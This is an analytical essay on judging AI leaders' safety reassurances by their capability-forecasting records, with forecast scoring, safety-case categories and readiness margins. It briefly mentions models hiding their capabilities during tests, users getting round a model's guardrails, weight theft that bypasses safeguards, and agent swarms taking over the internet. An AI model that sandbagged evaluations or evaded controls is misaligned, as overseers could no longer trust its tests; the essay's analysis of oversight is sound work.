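# How to weigh AI leaders' safety reassurances when their capability forecasts are unreliable

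## The observer's problem and the terms needed to judge it

AI company leaders make two kinds of public statement about their technology. A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. A safety reassurance is a statement that an AI system's risks are low, that its developers have them under control, or that safeguards will arrive in time. Investors, legislators and ordinary users hear both from the same few people and have to decide how much of each to believe.

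*The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in January 2026, contains both a reassurance and a capability forecast. Amodei wrote "I believe deeply in our ability to prevail", and later that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away". By powerful AI he meant roughly a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Both statements are milder in context, because he added that powerful AI could also be considerably further off, and most of the essay is about dangers. By September he had grown more worried, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Still, a reader deciding whether to share his January confidence has no direct way to check it.

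A leader who keeps wrongly announcing that human-level AI is a year or two off may also be unreliable about safety. But listeners can infer this from the forecasts only if the errors are consistent in some way and whatever causes them also affects what the leader says about risk. Both conditions are empirical questions, so listeners can't take either for granted.

The underlying difficulty is that outsiders see less than company staff do. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Company staff can examine all of that, but outsiders see only what the company publishes and what it lets visiting evaluators examine.

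The speaker also gains when listeners believe the reassurance, since calm customers keep buying and calm legislators have less reason to step in. In September 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop AI development, as Shontell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*. Listeners can't inspect the intention behind this reassurance. OpenAI was also planning to sell shares to the public when he spoke, although he called the offering "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and put it off until 2027.

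### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Philosophers know the general version of this as the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson who cannot judge a subject could have good reason to trust one supposed expert over another. He listed five places to look:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. agreement from other experts;
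3. appraisals by people who assess experts, including formal credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their past track records.

Goldman's layperson chooses between two rival experts, but someone listening to an AI company leader often has no rival with the same access to compare and must decide how far to believe one person. All five kinds of evidence still apply, but each is harder to use in the AI case, some much more so than others.

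Goldman divides the statements in an argument into exoteric ones, whose truth a layperson can check, and esoteric ones, which belong to the field of expertise and which the layperson cannot check. His layperson mostly lacks training, whereas people judging claims about AI often lack access. Even a professor of machine learning can't assess the premise "our internal tests found nothing alarming" if she has never seen the tests, so nearly everyone outside the company is a novice on such premises.

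Goldman allows that a layperson who can't follow the details of a debate may still take it as a sign of greater expertise when one side keeps producing rebuttals that the other cannot answer. But he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. Chief executives get a lot of practice at interviews, and they seldom debate anyone who has the same internal data.

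Weighing agreement among experts requires the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If a leader is three times as likely to call a model safe when it is safe as when it is not, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 3.

Goldman uses this ratio to ask what a second expert adds. Let H be the claim, X the fact that one expert believes it and Y the fact that another does. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is

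P(X | H) × P(Y | X and H), divided by P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and not H),

where P(X | H) means the probability of X if H is true. Suppose the second expert would follow the first just as often when H is false as when it is true. Then the two Y terms are equal and cancel, and what remains is the ratio for the first expert alone. The second expert doesn't have to be a slavish disciple for this to happen. Someone who goes along with the first expert 80% of the time, regardless of whether H is true, adds nothing. What matters is whether the second expert would have caught the first one's mistake.

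Leaders of rival AI companies may do badly on that test. At the end of November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei's position that autumn differed in detail, but he also wanted to keep building, though more slowly. Their agreement should not count as two independent judgments that building can go on safely, because Altman and Amodei each run a company that depends on it going on, and each might well have reached that view whether or not it was true.

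Outside experts are more independent, but they know less about unreleased systems, and their consensus forecasts have also been wrong. A panel of experts assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress close to what company leaders were predicting, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. But in an earlier study by the same institute, outsiders underestimated the pace of progress. In 2022, experts expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters, people selected for their strong records in forecasting tournaments, expected it in 2035, but a Google system did it in July 2025.

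Credentials are of limited help. In Goldman's account they also rest on agreement, because a certifying body passes candidates who have mastered the methods it regards as fundamental. Research on the safety of advanced AI has no settled methods for such a body to test. Amodei has good credentials. He and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the pattern by which AI systems improve predictably with more computing power and training, and he has worked on AI risk since 2016. This is a reason to think he understands the safety question, but it has little bearing on how candid he can be about his conclusions.

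Interests are the easiest of the five to find out about. Goldman's example is a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses that nonprofit organisations had sponsored, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions. Of those that drug companies had sponsored, 5% did. A reader therefore learns rather little from a company-sponsored analysis with nothing bad to report, because 95% of them have nothing bad to report. (The gap doesn't prove that the company analyses were wrong. Companies may have chosen to sponsor work on their better drugs.)

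Goldman treats a difference in interest as a reason to prefer the less interested expert, but this is not much use if everyone with inside knowledge has a stake. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero considers cases where all the experts may be biased or may want something other than what the listener wants, and suggests that such cases may be the usual ones. He also points out that lacking good grounds to trust a speaker's sincerity is not always the same as having good grounds to distrust it, a distinction that is easy to miss in arguments about AI companies.

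That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the layperson's best source. Laypeople can use them because some statements that only an expert can judge at first can later be checked by anyone. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only an astronomer could judge it, but on the day itself anyone in the street in Santa Fe can. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, a layperson can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the person must have some special way of knowing.

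Capability forecasts can more or less be checked when their date arrives, because people can then see whether the system exists, or at least argue about it on roughly equal terms. Many safety reassurances have no such date. If a company says its safeguards would stop a determined attacker and no determined attacker turns up, the public learns almost nothing about whether the safeguards work.

A safety reassurance can also come true by luck. Goldman points out that a correct answer is most impressive when there were countless ways to be wrong, as with choosing the sequence of steps that lands a spaceship on the moon. "This year's model will not cause a catastrophe" is a yes-or-no prediction, and in most years it would come true even if the speaker had no insight.

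Outsiders most want to know about safety, but the record they can score most easily is AI leaders' capability forecasts, so it is tempting to use that record to judge the leaders' safety reassurances.

### Three ways to be wrong, and a score

A forecaster can be unreliable in several ways, and which one it is affects how a listener should respond. Suppose three forecasters each give a probability for ten questions of the form "Will an AI system do this by the end of the year?", and five of the ten events happen.

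| Events | Outcome | Ruth | Omar | Inge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | happened | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | did not happen | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 6 | happened | 20% | 60% | 5% |
| 7 to 10 | did not happen | 20% | 60% | 5% |
| Average probability | 50% happened | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Brier score | | 0.160 | 0.245 | 0.183 |

Calibration means that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Ruth is calibrated because four of the five events she gave an 80% chance happened, and so did one of the five she gave a 20% chance.

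Directional bias is a tendency to err in one direction. Omar's probabilities are too high at both levels he used. Events he gave a 90% chance happened 80% of the time, and events he gave a 60% chance happened 20% of the time. He expected seven or eight events to happen, and five did. When every question has a deadline, giving too high a probability amounts to predicting that events will happen too early.

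Overconfidence here means stating probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the record supports. Inge is overconfident because she said 95% when she should have said 80%, and 5% when she should have said 20%. Her average is still exactly right, so she has no directional bias. In everyday speech people would probably call Omar overconfident too, which is a good reason to keep the terms "overconfidence" and "directional bias" separate.

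The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. For Ruth, eight events each have a gap of 0.2, which squares to 0.04. The other two, events 5 and 6, each have a gap of 0.8, which squares to 0.64. The total is 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.60, and dividing by ten gives 0.16. Omar's score of 0.245 is only slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50% to everything.

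Yet Omar knows as much as Ruth, because all three forecasters sort the ten events into the same likely and unlikely groups. A listener who knew Omar's habit could read his 90% as 80% and his 60% as 20%, and recover Ruth's forecasts exactly. A forecaster with a poor score can therefore still be well worth listening to, if the error is consistent enough to correct.

Ten forecasts are also very few. If event 5 had gone the other way, Ruth would have scored 0.100 and Inge 0.0925, and the overconfident forecaster would have beaten the careful one.

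Real forecasts are harder to score than these because most of them don't include probabilities. Amodei's "could be as little as 1–2 years away" gives no probability and, on its own, is compatible with almost any outcome. By contrast, Gizmodo quotes Elon Musk, who also runs an AI developer, as "100%" sure that by 2030 an AI system will exceed the intelligence of all human beings combined. If people can agree on what would count, that forecast will score either 0, the best possible result, or 1, the worst.

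### What an incentive does to a reassurance

Listeners often dismiss a company leader's case for safety because the leader profits from it, which is sometimes fair but doesn't refute an argument they can check for themselves. Suppose a leader argues that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, because making one takes a certain laboratory skill and the model failed every test of that skill. A listener who can work out whether the weapon really takes that skill, and whether failing those tests shows that the model lacks it, has no need to consider the leader's motives, because the answers don't depend on who profits. Goldman calls this direct justification, meaning that the listener accepts a conclusion because she can see for herself that the premises are true and that they support it.

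But the listener has only the leader's word for a report such as "the model failed every test." The leader's incentive is a good reason to discount that report, because it makes the leader more likely to say such a thing even if it is false. The leader need not be lying, since Goldman notes that interests can bias the opinions of sincere people. Most reassurances combine reasoning that anyone can check with reports that outsiders cannot check, and only the reports should be discounted because of the incentive.

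The likelihood ratio also limits how far a listener should discount a reassurance. The more likely a leader is to call the model safe even if it is dangerous, the closer the ratio falls to 1. At 1, the statement is not evidence either way, and the listener should not change her belief. An incentive to reassure does not by itself push the ratio below 1. To treat a reassurance as a sign of danger, she would need some reason to think that leaders are more likely to offer one when the danger is real.

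## Sorting reassurances by how they depend on capability forecasts

A leader's record on capability forecasts can help a listener judge a safety reassurance only if the reassurance depends on such a forecast. Some depend on one completely and others hardly at all, so the listener has to work out how much a given reassurance does.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four categories of argument that a developer could use to argue that an AI system is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because the robber is in jail (control), because this robber does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service says it is safe (deference). For AI, deference means relying on the judgment of another AI system that people have good reason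 to trust.

Those categories suit a formal case about one system in one setting. Leaders' public reassurances are looser and often concern systems that nobody has built yet, so a slightly different division fits them better:

- An incapability claim is a reassurance that the system cannot do the dangerous thing.
- A control claim is a reassurance that safeguards will prevent harm even if the system could do the dangerous thing.
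- A readiness claim is a reassurance that safeguards will be in place before anyone needs them.
- A promise is a reassurance about the speaker's own future conduct, such as pausing or publishing test results.

Incapability claims and control claims correspond to Clymer and colleagues' inability and control arguments. Training a model to behave well counts here as a safeguard, so "our model is trustworthy" is also a control claim.

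### An example of each kind

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it made an incapability claim, writing that the model "remained below the thresholds of concern for ASL-3 bioweapons-related capabilities". ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is a set of protections that Anthropic's policy requires for models that might give real help to someone making a biological or similar weapon. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* objected that Anthropic had published test results without explaining how they led to this conclusion.

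Anthropic could not say the same about Opus 4, so it released that model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic described the standard as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers", which is a control claim. That claim would hold even if Opus 4 could help a terrorist, as long as the protections work as described.

The same protections also illustrate a reassurance about readiness. Anthropic's policy requires them for any model that has reached the danger threshold or that the company cannot show to be well below it. A company that says it will follow such a policy is claiming that its safeguards will be ready in time. Anthropic had started work on ASL-3 while its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need it, "in anticipation of near future model releases". In this case the safeguards were in place when Anthropic released the first model that might have needed them.

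In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that he thought it possible to build AI safely, and promised that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". On the same day, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say in their post where the first limit on AI should be set, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen if one did not. Stephen Downes, who writes a newsletter about online learning, read OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

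Leaders often combine several kinds of reassurance. Amodei wrote in the same essay that with the right choices people can make the risks of AI "very small". This is partly a control claim, since it assumes that good safeguards would work, and partly a readiness claim, since someone has to make the right choices in time. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also granted that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. So a listener could reasonably accept Amodei's claim for today's models and doubt it for the next ones.

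### How companies moved from incapability to safeguards

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, and later on trustworthiness. They thought inability arguments would stop working as AI became useful. A system that could do half of a large country's mental work, measured by economic value, could probably also do some dangerous things, such as earning money online and using it to run more copies of itself.

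The shift from reassurances based on inability to reassurances based on control began in earnest about a year after they wrote. Anthropic had released every model before Opus 4 under its baseline protections, but it released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without saying the model was dangerous. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Later in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking as "high capability" models and activated the matching safeguards for the first time, also as a precaution and without "definitive evidence".

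Developers now find it hard to show that their models lack dangerous capabilities. The research group Epoch AI looked at public multiple-choice tests of knowledge related to biological risk. In early 2023, AI systems mostly scored below human experts, but within a few years they clearly outscored the experts and came close to full marks on most of the tests. The developer of such a model can no longer cite a failed test as evidence that it is harmless, although the model may still be of little use to an attacker, because making a weapon takes more than answering questions.

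An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that by November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced policies under which dangerous capabilities trigger stronger protections, and more than half of those policies dated from that year. In 2026 Anthropic was also publishing risk reports that assess its safeguards and security alongside its models' abilities. Companies still claim that some models, such as Sonnet 4, lack dangerous capabilities, but reassurances about the most capable models now rest largely on safeguards. A leader's record of forecasting capabilities is therefore less useful for judging those reassurances than it would have been in 2024.

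### What a wrong capability date does

A leader can expect a capability too early, so that it arrives later than forecast, or too late, so that it arrives sooner.

Incapability claims are undermined only when capabilities arrive sooner than forecast. Suppose a leader says that a dangerous capability is three years away, and his past forecasts have usually taken 50% longer than he said to come true. If that pattern holds, the capability is four and a half years away. A leader who usually predicts breakthroughs too early is therefore fairly reliable when he says that one is not imminent.

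The same check applies to sceptics who reassure people that AI cannot do something, or won't for a long time. Even those with nothing to sell can get the dates wrong. The experts who forecast when AI would win Mathematical Olympiad gold expected it to take about eight years, but it took about three. A similar error about a dangerous capability would leave people three years to prepare instead of eight.

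Even a claim about a model that already exists contains a small forecast. In Clymer and colleagues' account, the developer first has a red team, people who try to attack the system, list the ways it could cause a catastrophe. The red team then designs safe stand-in tasks, such as answering questions about bioweapon development, that any system capable of the real thing could also do. The system has to fail these tasks even after extra training on them. Without that training, failure might only mean that the testers prompted it badly or that the system was hiding what it could do.

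The model also has to keep failing at the dangerous task for as long as people use it, so this reassurance depends on a forecast. Outsiders keep finding ways to get more out of a released model, for instance by building software that helps it work through a problem in steps. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety by testing that the model also fails much easier versions of the task. In March 2024 they judged that the AI systems of the day seemed "utterly incapable" of causing a catastrophe. They may well have been right, but fourteen months later Anthropic could not rule out that one of its models could seriously help someone make a bioweapon.

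Control claims also become less reliable if capability arrives sooner than the developer expected, because safeguards that would hold a weaker system may not hold a stronger one. If capability arrives late, the developer has built stronger safeguards than it needed, which costs money but harms nobody. Control claims can also fail when the developer has judged capability correctly. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* accepted that Anthropic's Fable model was probably better than its rivals at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that Anthropic had been right to release it cautiously, but users apparently got round its guardrails shortly after the release. A thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can avoid the developer's guardrails entirely by running the model on other machines.

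So people who agree about capability can still disagree completely about control. Amodei said in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer. In November, more than two dozen sources told Axios that the gap between AI's power and people's ability to control it was widening dangerously fast (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). They and Amodei all expect powerful systems soon, so scoring their capability forecasts would not settle whether his confidence or their alarm is closer to the truth.

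Promises depend least on forecasting. If a leader promises to pause when AI reaches some level of capability, a wrong forecast means the promise falls due earlier or later than expected. Whether the leader keeps it is a matter of conduct, and the best evidence is what happened to earlier promises. Amodei's promise to stop has a further weakness because it takes effect only if he and his colleagues stop believing they can build AI safely. If they are wrong about safety and don't notice, they can continue without breaking the promise.

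### Readiness depends on two dates

A readiness claim compares the date when a dangerous capability arrives with the date when the safeguards are ready. Suppose a leader expects the capability in 24 months and the safeguards in 18, which leaves a margin of 6 months. The table shows how the margin changes if the dates move.

| What happens | Capability arrives (months) | Safeguards ready (months) | Margin (months) |
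|---|---|---|---|
| Both dates are right | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Capability takes 1.5 times as long, safeguards 2.5 times | 36 | 45 | −9 |
| Capability takes 0.8 times as long, safeguards are on time | 19.2 | 18 | 1.2 |

If the capability and the safeguards both arrive late, the leader was too optimistic about AI progress, but the public is still exposed to a danger for nine months without the safeguards. The safeguards are ready about five weeks before they are needed if the capability arrives early.

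Correcting only the capability date can make a bad reassurance look better. Suppose a listener knows from past forecasts that this leader's capabilities take 1.5 times as long as he says, but knows nothing about the accuracy of his safeguard dates. She moves the capability date from 24 months to 36 and leaves the safeguard date at 18, so the margin grows from 6 months to 18. If the safeguards in fact take 2.5 times as long as he says, they arrive at 45 months, 9 months after the capability, and her estimate of the margin is further from the truth than his.

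More generally, if capability takes *c* times as long as stated and safeguards take *s* times as long, the margin is 24*c* − 18*s* months, which is positive as long as *s* is less than four-thirds of *c*. The claim therefore still holds if the leader is equally over-optimistic about both dates. If both take 1.5 times as long, the margin grows to 9 months. But if capability takes 1.5 times as long and safeguards take twice as long, the margin is gone. These multipliers are invented. People can estimate *c* from a leader's past capability forecasts, but to estimate *s* they would need a record of past safeguard deadlines.

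There is some reason to think safeguards for very capable systems will be delayed more. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen safety arguments on how soon a developer could use them, how much confidence they could give and how well they would work for very powerful AI. None received the top rating on all three, and the researchers thought two important ways of arguing that an AI is trustworthy would probably need fundamental research advances, which are hard to schedule.

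The date when dangerous capabilities arrive and the date when safeguards are ready may also be linked. In September 2026 Amodei argued that pausing AI in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, whereas they can learn a lot from current models. If he is right, some safeguard work can't start until the danger is fairly close, so a delay in capability would not give researchers equal extra time to prepare safeguards.

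The standard for being ready can also be unclear. OpenAI's proposal would require developers to show that "sufficient safeguards are in place" before they pass each capability threshold. But the update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable and which safeguards a given capability requires. Without such methods, a company could meet its deadline by deciding that weaker safeguards are sufficient.

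A company can change both when a capability arrives and when the safeguards for it are ready. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The delay pushes the capability date back, and the extra staff should help the safeguards be ready sooner.

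In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet, but he has not publicly given a date for safeguards. He has said only that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. A six-week delay is about a ninth of the shorter period, one year. It also applies only to Anthropic's model, so a competitor could still reach the same capability on the original date.

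## Scoring AI company leaders' capability forecasts

To estimate *c*, the factor by which capabilities arrive later than a leader forecast, a listener needs a record of past forecasts. The dates are on record, so anyone can count how often they were too early and by how much. Most people have only an impression, usually that company leaders promise everything too soon. *The case for AGI by 2030*, a 2025 article, discusses when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) might arrive. One reader objected that it gave weight to the views of chief executives when it is "their job to overhype". That may describe their incentive fairly, but it doesn't show how far off their forecasts have been.

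### How to keep score

A fair count takes five steps:

1. Collect every dated forecast that the person made in a given period, including the dull ones.
2. Write down what would make each forecast true before looking at the outcome.
3. Record how confident the speaker was.
4. Note how early or late the event came, as well as whether it met the deadline.
5. Compare the result with what other people forecast for the same period.

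Collecting all of a leader's forecasts matters because leaders and their critics both choose which ones to mention. In a March 2025 interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei recalled predicting around 2019 that within five years AI models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. Both happened more or less on time, but he chose the example after he knew the outcome.

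In that interview he also made a new forecast, with "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confidence, that systems as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields would arrive in two, three or maybe four years. In the same month, Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. A reader can score Anthropic's forecast by the spring of 2027, but may have to wait until March 2029 to score Amodei's. If Amodei's forecast fails, he can fairly say that he allowed for a 20% or 30% chance of that. Taking his confidence as 75%, his Brier score will be about 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong.

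### Musk's "next year"

Elon Musk has one of the longest public forecasting records of anyone who runs an AI company, and much of it is bad. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla gave its first paid robotaxi rides in June 2025, in one city, with an employee in each car.

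Musk has made similar forecasts about AI in general. In 2020 he told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In 2024 he wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, offered to bet him $1 million that he was wrong, but Musk didn't accept. Jessica Taylor, who reviews AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, marked the 2024 forecast "mostly false", though she found it hard to judge because AI is so much better at some things than others. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human at anything, might come that year, and if not, "next year for sure", which sets a deadline of the end of 2026.

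These shouldn't count as three independent misses. Someone who says "next year" every year about the same event will be wrong every time but the last, so ten such forecasts are closer to one error than to ten. But Musk kept choosing short horizons after earlier dates had passed, and that does count against him.

Musk's record on AI may also turn out better than his record on cars. If AI becomes vastly smarter than humans in 2028, his 2020 forecast will have been about three years too early. AI experts surveyed in 2016 and 2022 typically predicted human-level AI around 2060, which would be about three decades too late.

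### Amodei's 90% of code

In the March 2025 interview, Amodei also said of AI writing 90% of code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. People have argued about this forecast ever since, largely because he didn't say whose code he meant.

If he meant all code everywhere, he was badly wrong. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, about the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI was producing 20% to 25% of the code that people put to use. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but better evidence points to a similar share. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of a sample of recent American Python code.

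Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interpreted Amodei's forecast more charitably, as a claim about his own company. Redwood, which does research on AI safety, estimated that seven months after the forecast, AI was writing about 50% of the code that staff added to the company's shared codebase. Including scripts that were run once and thrown away might have brought the share close to 90%. Taylor also marked the forecast false, "in the relevant sense", because counting raw lines of code would make it too easy to satisfy. One commenter on her review replied that lines of code were a fairly natural reading of Amodei's words.

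Later figures show roughly how far off his timing was. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026. By September 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of contributions to the codebase, according to a Chinese financial news summary of the company's share-sale filing (金融界, *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*, 2026).

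| Date | Months after the forecast | Share of Anthropic's code that AI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7 | about 50% (Redwood's estimate) |
| January 2026 | 10 | 70% to 90% (company spokesperson) |
| May 2026 | 14 | more than 80% |
| September 2026 | 18 | more than 90% |

AI probably began writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code between 14 and 18 months after Amodei spoke, 2.3 to 3 times the longest horizon he gave. Even then, the forecast came true in a narrower sense than many listeners must have imagined. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and Redwood guessed that engineers whose AI writes 90% of their code might be less than twice as productive.

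Redwood also scored Amodei's forecast. "Three to six months" suggests that he thought AI was about as likely to reach 90% before 4.5 months as after, and that he would have given perhaps a 65% chance to 90% within six months. On that reading, his Brier score is 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. Redwood thought it would have beaten him by a little over one bit, which means giving slightly more than twice the probability he did to what happened. He had implied a 35% chance that AI would miss the six-month mark, so Redwood would have said a bit over 70%.

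Redwood was more bothered by how Amodei graded his own forecast. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its customers. When Benioff asked whether Claude was really writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%", while a spokesperson told Nolan it was between 70% and 90%. Neither man was necessarily lying, but people scoring forecasts should take outcomes from figures that a company has formally published with a definition, not from interviews.

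Another of Amodei's forecasts can soon be checked. In January 2026 he predicted that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a figure from September that makes his forecast look too early, although R&D is a broader category than software engineering.

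### OpenAI, and goals that turn into forecasts

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Because he wrote "may", no outcome could have proved him wrong. By the end of 2025 his forecast fitted AI companies, where agents were writing a large share of the code, much better than it fitted other employers. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the share of work tasks done with AI's help at 5.7%, though most forecasters had expected only 4%.

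Altman has since conceded part of the point. "We've all been too ambitious on timelines," he told a podcaster in August 2026, referring to how fast people and businesses adopt AI, not how fast it improves. He had underestimated how attached people are to their usual tools and suppliers. *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time* (Wright, 2026) calls even this concession a camouflaged sales pitch, citing a 2025 blog post in which Altman had argued that superintelligence would emerge slowly enough for people to get used to it.

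OpenAI's best-known success is hard to score because the company first stated it as a goal. In October 2025 it set a goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman said at the time that "we may totally fail at this goal", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported. The Information nevertheless described it as a "very specific prediction". In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal, and later that month Altman told developers that the company had predicted this a year earlier, according to *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026).

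So the goal became a forecast once OpenAI had met it. If the company had missed, Altman could have pointed to his caveat. A company that sets many ambitious goals and later describes the ones it met as predictions will appear to forecast very well without having forecast anything. The fair way to treat a goal is to record it when it is announced, along with any probability of success the speaker gives, and to keep it in the record if it fails. OpenAI didn't give a probability, so its goal can't get a Brier score. OpenAI could also do a lot to meet its own goal, such as giving the project more staff and computing power, but it couldn't do as much to make a forecast about the whole industry come true.

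OpenAI also decided whether it had succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims success "according to our measurements", and defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reports that in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once. A research lead at OpenAI said later in September that its models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. These figures are consistent with OpenAI's definition, since an intern also needs supervision, but someone who had expected a system that could work alone for days would mark the goal as missed.

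### Schmidt, Marcus and LeCun

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said it was likely that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would emerge within a year. Todd dates the forecast to July 2025 and notes that Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy". Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Millennium result is the test, and it holds up, Schmidt was about two months too early.

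Almost nobody else's forecast was close. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind, and their median answer was about 2054. Even Todd, who expected fast progress, gave it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

Marcus has also been right about some things. He predicted that in 2025 no single AI system would manage more than four of the difficult tasks on a list he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, and Taylor marked that correct. He has tended to do well when predicting that AI won't soon be reliable at a wide range of things, but he did badly when he ruled out a breakthrough in one field.

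Yann LeCun made a different mistake in January 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He argued that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were correctly answering questions about this. LeCun could reply that a correct answer doesn't prove the model understands tables, so a scorer needs to decide beforehand what would count as learning. A forecast that AI will "never" do something has no deadline, so it can look sound for years and then suddenly prove wrong.

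### What other forecasters expected

Individual hits and misses mean little without knowing how hard the questions were. Two large groups of forecasters answered questions about the same period.

At the end of 2024, a project called AI Digest collected forecasts for the coming year from 421 people. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened. Each test named in the table is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing AI systems.

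| Question | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
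| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

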